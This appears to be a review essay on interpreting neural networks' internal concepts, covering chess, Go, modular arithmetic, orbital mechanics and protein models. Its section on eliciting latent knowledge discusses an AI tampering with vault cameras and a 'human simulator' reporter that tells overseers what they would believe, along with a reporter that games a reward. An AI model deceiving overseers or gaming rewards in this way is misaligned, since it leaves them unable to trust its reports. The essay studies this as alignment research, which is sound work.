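Wentworth and Lorell expect many different systems to arrive at natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest quantity that mediates between its observables and so should suit a system with limited capacity. They present this as an intuition and cite evidence that separately trained networks end up with similar representations. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks' representations grow more alike as the networks improve, even when they are trained on different kinds of data such as images and text, because they approach a shared statistical model of reality. A common test of similarity finds each input's nearest neighbours in the activations of two networks and counts how many are the same.

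*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as "overwhelming" but sees no consensus on what the networks converge to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, draws on *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) to argue that some of the apparent similarity may come from chance correlations. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), networks converged on which inputs are related to which, both among close neighbours and across the whole set, but the convergence weakened as the researchers required closer agreement on distances.

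Little of this evidence concerns systems that play games. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied vision and language and have hardly looked at models of how actions change a situation. Similarity between networks also would not show that their concepts have counterparts in ours, because two Go programs could share a concept that no human player has.

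### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even where people have a matching concept, somebody has to find the match, and the obvious method is to train a translator. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain how this could go wrong. In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor works out what the vault's cameras will show after any sequence of actions, and a planner chooses the actions whose predicted footage looks best. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that the diamond appeared safe after a thief had taken it. The predictor might have internal quantities that track the tampering, but a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong.

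People could train a second model, called a reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They can reward only answers they can check. Two different reporters could do equally well in this training. A direct translator works out what the predictor's state implies about the diamond. A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe. The two give the same answers whenever the person would be right, which covers all the training examples if the trainers labelled them correctly. If the thief has replaced the camera's view with a picture of the diamond, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

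A reporter for a chess network could fail in the same way. If people trained it on comments approved by grandmasters, it might learn to predict what a grandmaster would think of a position. Its comments would be fluent and mostly true of chess, but they would be wrong about the network wherever the network knew more than grandmasters do. Davidson's interpreter also starts by assuming that the speaker is right, and has to use the interpreter's own beliefs to judge what is right. Training a reporter on that principle rewards any interpretation that makes the network agree with the reporter's trainers.

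Chess offers a partial check that the vault lacks. Endgame tables give the result of some positions that no grandmaster can judge, so asking who wins in those positions can distinguish the two reporters. But the tables don't list the network's reasons for a move, so a reporter could pass this test and still invent the reasons.

ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a direct translator distinguishes situations that look identical on camera and a human simulator doesn't. The counterexample is a reporter that earns the reward without translating anything, by using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to vary its answers.

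No known training method guarantees a direct translator. Later experiments have mostly supported the assumption that there is hidden knowledge to elicit. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and work that found, without using labels, directions in a model's activations that track whether statements are true. Such a direction is hard to interpret because it could instead track what people generally believe, which is mostly true. The approach also doesn't carry over directly to a chess network, whose inputs are positions rather than statements.

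The paper proposes training a language model under a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and indicating each time how good the evaluator is. At deployment, the user would ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. Since nobody can provide training examples from an ideal evaluator, the model has to extrapolate beyond the best one available. The human simulator is an example of a reporter that can fit all its training data and still extrapolate wrongly.

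### New words for machine concepts

If people lack a concept, they may be able to learn a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, recommend that research on understanding AI take this approach. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they expect the gap to widen as machines surpass people. A good new word would be general enough to reuse and specific enough to be informative, like "fork" and "pin" in chess. It would also remind researchers that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one. There was no such reminder in the name "sentiment neuron", which OpenAI researchers gave to a single number in a language model that roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative.

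One objection to coining new words is that a long enough description in existing words would work just as well. Hewitt and colleagues concede that any concept may be describable this way, but they think the result would be too cumbersome, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. If they are right, the problem is again one of length. They also accept that naming a concept doesn't make anyone understand it. The learner has to be able to grasp the concept, as four top grandmasters could with some of AlphaZero's chess concepts.

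Their method works on language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers. The researchers add a new word to the vocabulary, put it into requests such as "Give me a … answer", and adjust only that word's numbers until the model responds in the intended way. In one early experiment, they trained a word on answers that Google's model Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for answers that were "extremely" the new word, Gemma rated those answers 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for the opposite. In one case, they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was the opposite of the new word, and Gemma refused, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals. A person can learn something from this about what the model treats as a good answer, though the difference in scores is modest.

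Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went further and asked the model what its new words meant. They trained words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and one-sentence answers, without ever showing the model a definition. To test the model's definition of a word, they put it into the request in place of the word and measured whether the model behaved the same way. The table gives some of the results, where 0% is the model's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

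| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the words themselves, but a stronger model, Gemini, wrote them from the model's answers to a twelve-part questionnaire. A high score also doesn't show that a description is accurate. The description for wrong answers called for random words, strings of characters and misspellings, although the training examples were simply incorrect answers. Following it made the model's answers even more wrong than the examples, which explains the 127%. The description might be true of what the word had come to mean inside the model, or it might just be another way to get bad answers.

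Some of the synonyms worked on machines for no reason that a person could see. As a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers, Gemma gave "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a Gemini model's median fell from 37 to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, and they show a risk in testing a text only by its effect on another model. A natural language autoencoder, for example, turns an activation into text and then tries to rebuild the activation from that text. It could succeed with words that mean something different to people.

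*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) repeated the exercise with another model, Mistral 7B. For a word trained on short answers, the model gave sensible synonyms such as "brief" and "succinct". For a word trained on answers suited to children, it sometimes gave made-up words, including "poornessily", which it defined as "making things simple and easy to understand for everyone". Park and colleagues suspect that these were failed attempts to output the new word itself. A plain English instruction worked about as well as the new word for short answers. It worked better for child-friendly ones, where the instruction closed 86% of the gap and the new word closed 69%.

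That comparison reveals a weakness in most of these experiments: people chose the concepts and already had words for them. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing an unnamed concept when they trained a word on responses to which a Gemini model assigned a higher probability than to a reference answer. The smaller model met that standard 67% of the time when the request contained the word, compared with 28% when it contained five examples instead. So a model can learn to use a word for something that people can't easily describe, but the experiment did not test whether a person could learn what the word meant. A chess network has no vocabulary to extend, so researchers would first have to connect it to a language model.

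## Tests where the right answer is known

An explanation is hard to score when nobody has an independent record of what it should contain. A few domains have such a record, so researchers can compare an explanation with the truth instead of judging it by how convincing it sounds. Chess has endgame tables, small networks can learn arithmetic that people already understand, and the planets follow a simple, known law.

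### Endgame tables

An endgame table gives the correct result for every chess position with a chosen set of pieces, but no explanation. A program computes it without any training, working backwards from the end of the game. The program lists every legal arrangement of the pieces, with each side to move, and marks the ones where Black is in checkmate. It then marks every position from which White can give checkmate in one move, then every position in which all of Black's moves lead to a marked position, and so on, going back one half-move each time. It finds Black's wins in the same way, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to positions in tables with fewer pieces, so programmers build the smaller tables first.

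Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free table for seven pieces in 2018, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a post on the chess site Lichess. It covers about 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes, or only about a third of a bit per position, so the compression must exploit a lot of regularity. At ten bits per word, the compressed table would still fill nearly 150 million books. A partial table for eight pieces followed in February 2026, and Lichess' *Op1* gives its size as 63 tebibytes.

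Much of what the tables contain makes no sense to people. *Tablebase revelations* (2026) points to an eight-piece position that takes 584 moves to win. The Dutch writer Tim Krabbé played through some earlier record wins and thought a grandmaster would understand the moves no better than a beginner.

Every entry in a table is a fact about chess, whereas a trained network also has accidental quirks. Tables can therefore test whether a description in words is accurate, short and useful, but not whether it is faithful to a network.

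### From tables to rules

The ending of king and pawn against king compresses well. Without mirror images, the pawn has 24 possible squares and each king has 64, and either side may be to move, so a simple table needs 24 × 64 × 64 × 2 = 196,608 entries. With one bit per entry for win or draw, the table is equivalent to a text of about 20,000 words. Players need only about a page of rules. If the lone king is too far away to catch the pawn, the pawn promotes. Otherwise, the result usually depends on whether the stronger side's king can reach certain key squares. For a pawn in its own half of the board and not on an edge file, these are the three adjacent squares two ranks ahead of it.

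By the early 1980s several researchers had turned such ideas into programs with at most a few dozen rules that agreed with the table on every position. One of them, Tim Niblett, published a strategy for the ending and a proof that it was correct. Niblett and Alen Shapiro also used a program to induce the classification rules from examples. This ending is easy partly because positions with the same result lie close together, and partly because players had already found and named the important ideas.

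Ross Quinlan, a pioneer of programs that learn decision trees, tried a harder chess ending, with king and rook against king and knight. The task was to determine whether the side with the knight would lose within three half-moves. *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes the task as covering 1.4 million positions, each represented by 49 yes-or-no attributes. Only 715 different combinations of attributes occurred, and a correct tree needed about 150 nodes. A tree trained on a fifth of the combinations classified 84% of the others correctly, compared with 65% for always guessing the more common answer.

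Most of the compression came from the attributes, which Quinlan had needed about two months to devise. Each combination of attributes stood for about 2,000 positions on average before the program had learned anything. The finished tree was exact, fast and of reasonable length, but it taught its readers nothing. Michie complained that chess experts could not make sense of it.

Shapiro responded by changing the structure of the rules. The ending was king and rook against king and a pawn one step from promotion, with more than 200,000 positions. A chess expert divided the question into nine smaller ones, such as whether the defender could delay the promotion, and the program learned a small tree for each. The 36 attributes produced 3,196 combinations, and the rules classified all of them correctly. Because each tree corresponded to a question that a player might ask, Shapiro and Michie could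 add a "self-commenting facility" that printed the reasons for a verdict in English. The comments were guaranteed to be faithful because they restated the rules that the program had just applied. However, a person had to find the smaller questions first.

This kind of treatment did not work for the chess ending of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a position in which the knight's side seemed able to defend, and players considered the ending a draw. In 1983 Ken Thompson's table showed that the bishops generally win, although winning the knight can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, a British specialist in chess endings, worked with Michie's group to try to master the ending. He studied long sequences of best play and later had access to the table itself, but did not learn to win reliably against its defence.

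Roycroft had something close to the lazy version of Filan's goal. He was an able and motivated expert who could look up as many moves as he needed in the table, but that wasn't enough for him to learn the skill. One person's failure can't prove that the ending has no teachable rules, though. The grandmaster John Nunn later wrote whole books based on the tables for endings of this general kind.

Sadikov and Bratko, researchers in Ljubljana, then stopped requiring perfect play. They wanted a program to reach its goals as reliably as a human expert, but not necessarily as quickly as the table. In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases* (2006), they proposed a method that automatically divides an ending into stages with different objectives and learns a separate way of evaluating positions for each stage. The program then looks ahead and chooses the moves that score best.

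*Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2009), by Matej Guid, Martin Možina and colleagues, took the idea further, on checkmating with a bishop and a knight. The program found positions where its current rules went wrong, a chess expert explained what the rules had missed, and the program learned again with that explanation as a constraint. This produced a list of ten goals in order of priority, plus a default. A player who can't yet force checkmate tries to confine the enemy king near the correct corner, and a player who can't do that tries to block its way to the wrong one. The default is to keep the kings close together.

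A player who follows these goals won't reproduce the table's moves but can still win. With perfect play this checkmate never takes more than 33 moves, and the rules of chess allow 50 without a capture or a pawn move, so a player can waste about a third of those 50 moves and still win. Two bishops against a knight may need 66 perfect moves, so the same rule leaves no room for wasted moves in the hardest positions. How well a table can be put into words depends on both how regular the table is and how much error the task allows.

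### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a network for which it is easy to tell whether a description captures how the network works or is merely true of the domain. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and start again from 0 after 112. So 100 + 20 gives 7, much as ten o'clock plus five hours gives three o'clock. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training. The network soon got all of those right, but it learned to add the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data.

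"It adds the numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113" predicts nearly every answer but leaves out how the network gets there. By examining the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on a circle. It represents a as the cosine and sine of an angle, w·a, and does the same with b. It then combines them with a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(w·a) · cos(w·b) − sin(w·a) · sin(w·b) = cos(w·(a + b))

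For every possible answer c, the network computes a score that is highest when c equals the sum. It does this at five different speeds around the circle, so that

score(c) ≈ Σ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where each αₖ is a fixed weight.

One speed would not be enough to separate the right answer from wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, almost the same as the 1 for the right answer. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. With equal weights, its cosines at the five speeds add up to about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

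This formula, which has five frequencies and five weights, accounts for 95% of the variation in the scores of a network with more than 200,000 adjustable numbers. To test whether the network depends on these frequencies, Nanda and colleagues removed the five from its computation, and performance fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, performance improved slightly. So the network uses what the formula describes, which a probe could not have shown.

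The formula also adds better than the network. When the researchers replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error measure on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% that the formula misses therefore seems to be mostly noise that hurts performance, and someone who wants to learn the method can ignore it without losing anything.

Networks trained on the same task don't always learn the same method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes later work that gave the method above its name, the "clock", and found that some networks use an alternative, the "pizza", and that networks sometimes run several methods in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings changes which circuits a network learns. Yet the trigonometry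 also appears in very different systems. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found it in an image generator that had learned to add numbers presented as pictures. An author who knew only the domain could describe the sums perfectly but would have to guess the network's method.

### Scoring an explanation by the proof it permits

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) found a way to grade an explanation of a network without relying on human judgment. They use the explanation to prove that the network reaches at least a certain accuracy. Running a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. A correct explanation of how the network works should allow a shorter proof, because whole groups of inputs can be handled together.

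Researchers trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. One sentence explains how the networks do it: they pay more attention to larger numbers and copy what they attend to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it. So if the input is one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets only slightly more than half of the attention. In such close cases, small effects that the explanation leaves out could change the answer.

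If the explanation doesn't cover some part of the network, however small, the proof must assume that part always does as much damage as it could. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing a proof, and the table shows three of them.

| Proof | How much of the explanation it uses | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | none | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | division into parts; order of the numbers hardly matters | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
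| Sub-cubic | nearly all of it | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on the fact that if these networks are right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, they are right on all the others. The third proof is 16 times shorter than the second, but its guarantee is much lower. For proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be better in networks that the explanation fitted more closely, as it should be if it measures faithfulness.

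The networks are almost always right, so a guarantee of 70% doesn't mean that the explanation is 30% wrong. The gap comes from many small irregularities, which Gross and colleagues call "structureless noise". In practice these irregularities mostly don't accumulate, but a proof has to establish that they can't. When the researchers simplified each of the network's matrices separately, the worst-case errors multiplied until the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small. If so, a short explanation of a larger network could be correct without having a short proof.

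*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) praises the method for measuring accuracy and simplicity together and for working with explanations from any source, provided they describe causes inside the network. So far, though, its main demonstration has used single-layer networks and a very simple task. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs gave no qualitatively new insight.

### Looking for Newton's law

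Planetary motion is a harder test because the right answer comes in two forms. Johannes Kepler described the shapes of the orbits, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, so good predictions alone don't show which one a network has learned, or whether it has learned either.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated ten million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the true positions, even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. They reasoned that if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should pick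 this up quickly and apply it to new cases.

The researchers used symbolic regression to turn the network's force predictions into a formula. This method searches through combinations of mathematical operations for a short expression that fits the data. They ran it on five samples, each drawn from many solar systems. In the formulas, m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

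| Source | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Sample 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had no single law and behaved as if it relied on separate rules of thumb for different cases. They found something similar in Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. A network trained on Othello games nearly always predicted legal moves. When they trained such a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong but the legal moves right. It had apparently kept only what its original task required about the board.

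The formulas are weak evidence about what the network computes. Symbolic regression always returns its best candidate, even when every candidate is bad, and the sines and cosines appear because the researchers allowed them in the search. As a check, they ran the same search on a simple predictor given the masses, positions and velocities directly, and the search recovered Newton's law all five times. The transformer had a harder task, because the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions don't reveal the force on it. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by providing two true force values from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a nonsensical law. The experiment is good evidence that Newton's law was not readily available to the network, but it doesn't identify what the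 network used instead.

Three years earlier, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, had recovered the law from a network. They used 30 years of real data on the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. Their network had a separate component for the interaction between each pair of bodies. They built in Newton's third law by requiring the interactions to be equal and opposite, and his second law by dividing the total on each body by a learned number to get its acceleration. The component therefore had to act as a force and the learned number as a mass. The network had to learn only how the force depended on the masses and the distance.

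Symbolic regression on that component tested over a hundred million expressions and ranked Newton's law of gravitation first. As with modular addition, the formula was more accurate than the network it came from. The network's predicted orbits drifted from the true ones after several months, while the formula's stayed closer. When Lemos and colleagues put the formula back into the simulator and estimated the masses again, the average error fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. They already knew the law they were looking for, but *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes earlier work in which the same approach produced a new formula that predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby structures.

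Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that much less built-in physics is enough, which addresses the concern that researchers could have put the answer into the design themselves. They traced part of the earlier failure to Vafa and colleagues' encoding of positions as 7,000 separate bins along each axis. The network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and never fully did. Liu and colleagues gave their network ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training so that it would learn to correct small errors.

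The network then learned different things depending on how many past positions it was given. When it was given the previous 100, a probe could read the dimensions of the elliptical orbit from the activations almost perfectly, but the force only roughly. When it was given just two, the probe could read the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less accurately. The first network resembled Kepler and the second Newton, although both had trained on the same orbits. Every sun in the data had the same mass, so the force depended only on the planet's position, which makes the Newtonian result less impressive.

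Kepler's version also gave more accurate predictions, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Explaining that network in terms of gravitational force would be correct physics, and a physicist might well prefer it, but the explanation would be unfaithful to how the network works. Nobody could detect the mistake from the network's predictions on ordinary orbits.

### Formula, program or prose

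The clearest successes here were formulas, which need variables. Symbolic regression can search millions of ways to combine variables, but someone or something has to supply them first. Lemos and colleagues designed their network so that one part would correspond to force and another to mass. Liu and colleagues point out that they had to know in advance what to look for when probing their network, and that the network never outputs Newton's equations. Variables are harder to find in chess, where Quinlan spent two months working on attributes.

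A program is a less demanding format, because it can be exactly right without containing any idea that a person would recognise. Quinlan's tree and the tables themselves are examples. Programs are therefore good for checking a claim but often poor for teaching.

Prose can be much shorter than either because it leaves some details for the reader to fill in. "Pay more attention to larger numbers and copy them" is a fair description of the networks that Gross and colleagues studied, but they had to turn it into code and mathematical bounds before they could measure how much it explained. The goals for checkmating with a bishop and a knight don't specify a move. A player has to look a few moves ahead to find one that serves the highest goal within reach, and two players might choose differently. Somebody has to decide which moves a goal such as "keep the kings close" allows before anyone can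 check the advice, even with a complete table of the ending.

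## Inspecting trained networks for concepts that have names

AlphaZero learned chess without being given concepts such as king safety, passed pawns or the value of a queen, so there is no list of the concepts it learned. Researchers can test whether the network computes something that matches a concept players already use. They can also split a network's activations into features and then look for names for them. Most work on games has taken the first approach, and most work in biology has taken the second.

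### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for a long list of human concepts. They defined each concept as a small program that assigns a number to any position. Many came from Stockfish 8, an old version of the chess engine that scored positions with a formula written by people. The formula had separate terms for material, mobility, king safety, threats and passed pawns. The researchers wrote other concepts themselves, such as whether a player is threatening checkmate.

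For each concept, the researchers fitted a probe to the activations of one layer, with a penalty on large weights that left most of the probe's weights at zero. Repeating this for every layer and for many saved versions of the network showed when in training and how deep in the network each concept became readable. Many human concepts were readable in the trained network but much less readable in early versions.

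They also tried to predict AlphaZero's own evaluation from a few concepts. Material explained it early in training, and mobility and king safety became important later. The implied piece values approached the textbook values of about three pawns for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, found a similar order by studying how successive versions played. Between 16,000 and 32,000 training steps, the program mainly got better at judging material. By 64,000 steps it had improved at king safety, and by 128,000 at telling which attacks would succeed. Kramnik judged moves, not activations, so the two results support each other.

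When McGrath and colleagues used a probe to predict Stockfish's total score, the largest errors came in positions where a player could capture a queen. Stockfish's formula counts the pieces on the board now, while the network's activations seem to reflect the capture about to happen, so the human concept is close to what the network computes but not the same. The researchers also split the activations into recurring components without using a list of concepts. Some components could be interpreted, for example as the moves available to the opponent, but others had no obvious meaning.

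The list of concepts also limited what the study could find. AlphaZero won 155 and lost six of 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, so at least part of what makes it stronger probably isn't in Stockfish's formula.

### Go terms from human commentary

Researchers can also take concepts from written commentary instead of defining them in code. Tomlin, He and Klein (2022), in *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations*, collected 10,000 Go games with comments by people. For each commented position, they used a probe to predict from a network's activations whether the comment contained a particular Go term. These terms included "atari", which means that the opponent can capture a group on the next move, and "ko", a fight in which the players could recapture the same stone forever.

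The probes worked on both a network trained to imitate human moves and one trained by reinforcement learning. They used each network's activations to predict when a commentator would use Go terms, and did best on the later layers. The reinforcement learning network is the more interesting case because it had no human games to copy.

Commentators leave out what they consider obvious, and they are sometimes wrong. A probe trained on their comments learns when a person would mention ko, which is not quite the same as when ko affects the network's output. ARC's human simulator has the same fault, since it reports what a person would believe. The method therefore gives good evidence that the network and the commentators distinguish similar things, but it can't show where the network is more accurate than the commentators.

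### Look-ahead in Leela

A network may contain a readable concept without using it to choose a move. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues tested directly for such use. They ran the network inside the chess engine Leela without search, so it had to choose a move in a single pass. This network keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares, which let them change the numbers for one square and leave everything else alone.

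The researchers used puzzles that Leela solves and a weaker network doesn't. In a typical puzzle, the player makes a surprising move, the opponent replies, and the player wins with a follow-up. For each puzzle, they made a second position with a small change that spoils the combination. They ran Leela on both positions. Then they ran it on the original again, but at one layer they replaced the numbers for one square with those from the altered position. If the correct first move became much less likely, Leela must have been relying on information it held about that square.

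Overwriting most squares made little difference, but in the middle layers, overwriting the square where the follow-up would land made a large difference, although no piece had yet moved there. Some attention heads, components that pass information between squares, carried information from the square of the follow-up back to the square of the first move. A probe predicted the follow-up with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line.

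This finding is more useful than a readable concept for explaining a decision. A sentence such as "it gives up the knight because the queen then mates on h7" is a causal claim, and the experiment shows how to check such a claim inside the network. The evidence comes from puzzles chosen because they require looking ahead, so it doesn't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

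*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to longer lines. The network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, in alternative lines as well as the main one. How far ahead it looked depended heavily on the position. *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) worked out which move the network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In some puzzles the middle layers favoured the right move and later layers overrode it, and the final layers tended to favour safe moves over aggressive ones. A commentator who saw only the output for those puzzles might wrongly write that the engine had missed the combination.

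### How features in biology networks get their names

Biologists, unlike chess players, have public databases that record what hundreds of thousands of proteins do, and often which parts of them do it. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and biologists call each position in the chain a residue. Swiss-Prot, a database that human curators check, might record that the histidine at position 130 takes part in a reaction. Researchers can compare such records with the residues on which a feature is active.

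Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, looked for named concepts in ESM-2, a network that learned to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They found up to 2,548 features per layer, roughly a quarter of the dictionary, that corresponded closely to a known concept, such as a binding site or a structural motif. At most 46 single neurons per layer matched a concept. The features covered at most 143 different concepts, so many shared a name, and the name alone doesn't show how they differ.

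Simon and Zou also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write descriptions of features. They gave the model proteins on which a feature was strongly or weakly active, along with the proteins' database entries. To test a description, they had the model use it to predict how active the feature would be on other proteins. The median correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72. This is a fair test of whether a description matches where a feature is active, but not of what the network uses the feature for.

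Other studies give the labeller different information. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) examines ESMFold, a program that predicts protein shapes, and gives its labeller, a language model, the physical surroundings of each residue, including how exposed it is to water. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) looks for features that follow the local geometry of the chain. *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) matches features against more than 20 sources of annotation. A feature that has no name under one scheme may therefore get one under another.

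Researchers can also start from a concept and search for features that match it. Brixi and colleagues (2025), in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, studied a network trained on trillions of letters of DNA. They took annotated stretches of genome and searched for features that were more active there than elsewhere. They found features for the boundaries between the parts of a gene that a cell keeps and the parts it cuts out, and for helices in the protein that a gene encodes. Another feature was active on viral DNA that had become part of bacterial genomes. It also responded to the short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store in their CRISPR immune systems, as expected if the label is right. This kind of search can find good matches for particular concepts, but it doesn't show what share of the features in the dictionary have names.

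### Three labelling rates that don't compare

Three recent projects do give figures for a whole dictionary, and they range from 14% to 100%.

The highest figure, 100%, is for ESMC, a protein model that Biohub (2026), a non-profit research institute, released in May 2026. ESMC learned from about 2.8 billion sequences. The dictionary for layer 60 of its largest version has 16,384 features, of which 64 are active at each residue. AI agents running on GPT-5 wrote a description of every feature. Hu, Cheng and colleagues give the counts by category in *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026). The largest groups are structural motifs (3,096 features) and sites that bind other molecules (2,984). Another 1,189 features concern catalysis. Yoo's seminar slides, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, describe how the agents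 proposed a description, checked it against proteins they had set aside, and revised it. The 100% figure is the share of features that have a description, regardless of its quality.

Geneformer reads which genes are active in a single cell. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained a dictionary for each of Geneformer's 18 layers, which gave 82,525 features that were active at least once on test data. Kendiukhov compared the 20 genes on which each feature was most active with the gene lists in five databases. A feature counted as annotated if the overlap with any list was larger than chance would predict. This was true of 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of the 24,527 features from scGPT, a similar cell model.

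*RumiFold* (Lu, Bau and Jin, 2026) uses the strictest rule for labeling features. RumiFold is a language model trained to predict protein shapes from its own activations and to answer questions about proteins. The researchers compared its features with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts and labeled a feature only if it predicted a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary of the same size did. Only 13.7% of live features passed, compared with 1.1% for the untrained dictionary.

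| Network | What counts as a label | Share of features |
|---|---|---|
| ESMC, layer 60 | an AI agent's written description | 100% |
| Geneformer | top 20 genes overlap with any list in five databases | 52.4% |
| scGPT | same as Geneformer | 31.0% |
| ESMC, final layer | predicts a concept on held-out proteins better than an untrained dictionary | 21.3% |
| RumiFold | same as ESMC, final layer | 13.7% |
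| Untrained dictionary | same as ESMC, final layer | 1.1% |

ESMC appears twice because Lu and colleagues also applied their rule to its final layer, where 21.3% of features passed. The two dictionaries come from different layers, so the rule may not explain the whole gap between 21.3% and 100%. But agents asked to describe the final layer's features would presumably have written something for every one.

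The rule for Geneformer is easier to satisfy than the one for RumiFold, because a match with any entry in any of the databases counts, and the match doesn't have to predict anything about new cells. Kendiukhov found 336,067 matches for 43,241 annotated features, or nearly eight each, and somebody would still have to choose among them to write a label. The statistical test also compares the 20 genes with a random draw. Genes that are active in the same cells often work in the same process, so a feature that only tracks which genes are active together can easily match an entry.

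Researchers also choose the percentage's denominator, the number of features to label. Kendiukhov gave each layer's dictionary 4,608 entries, and 99.5% of them were live, so the total of 82,525 live entries mostly reflects that choice. Kendiukhov reads the total as at least 82,525 biological concepts inside the model, which seems too generous. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that, for the same network, a small dictionary might have a single feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one might have separate features for zinc, iron and calcium.

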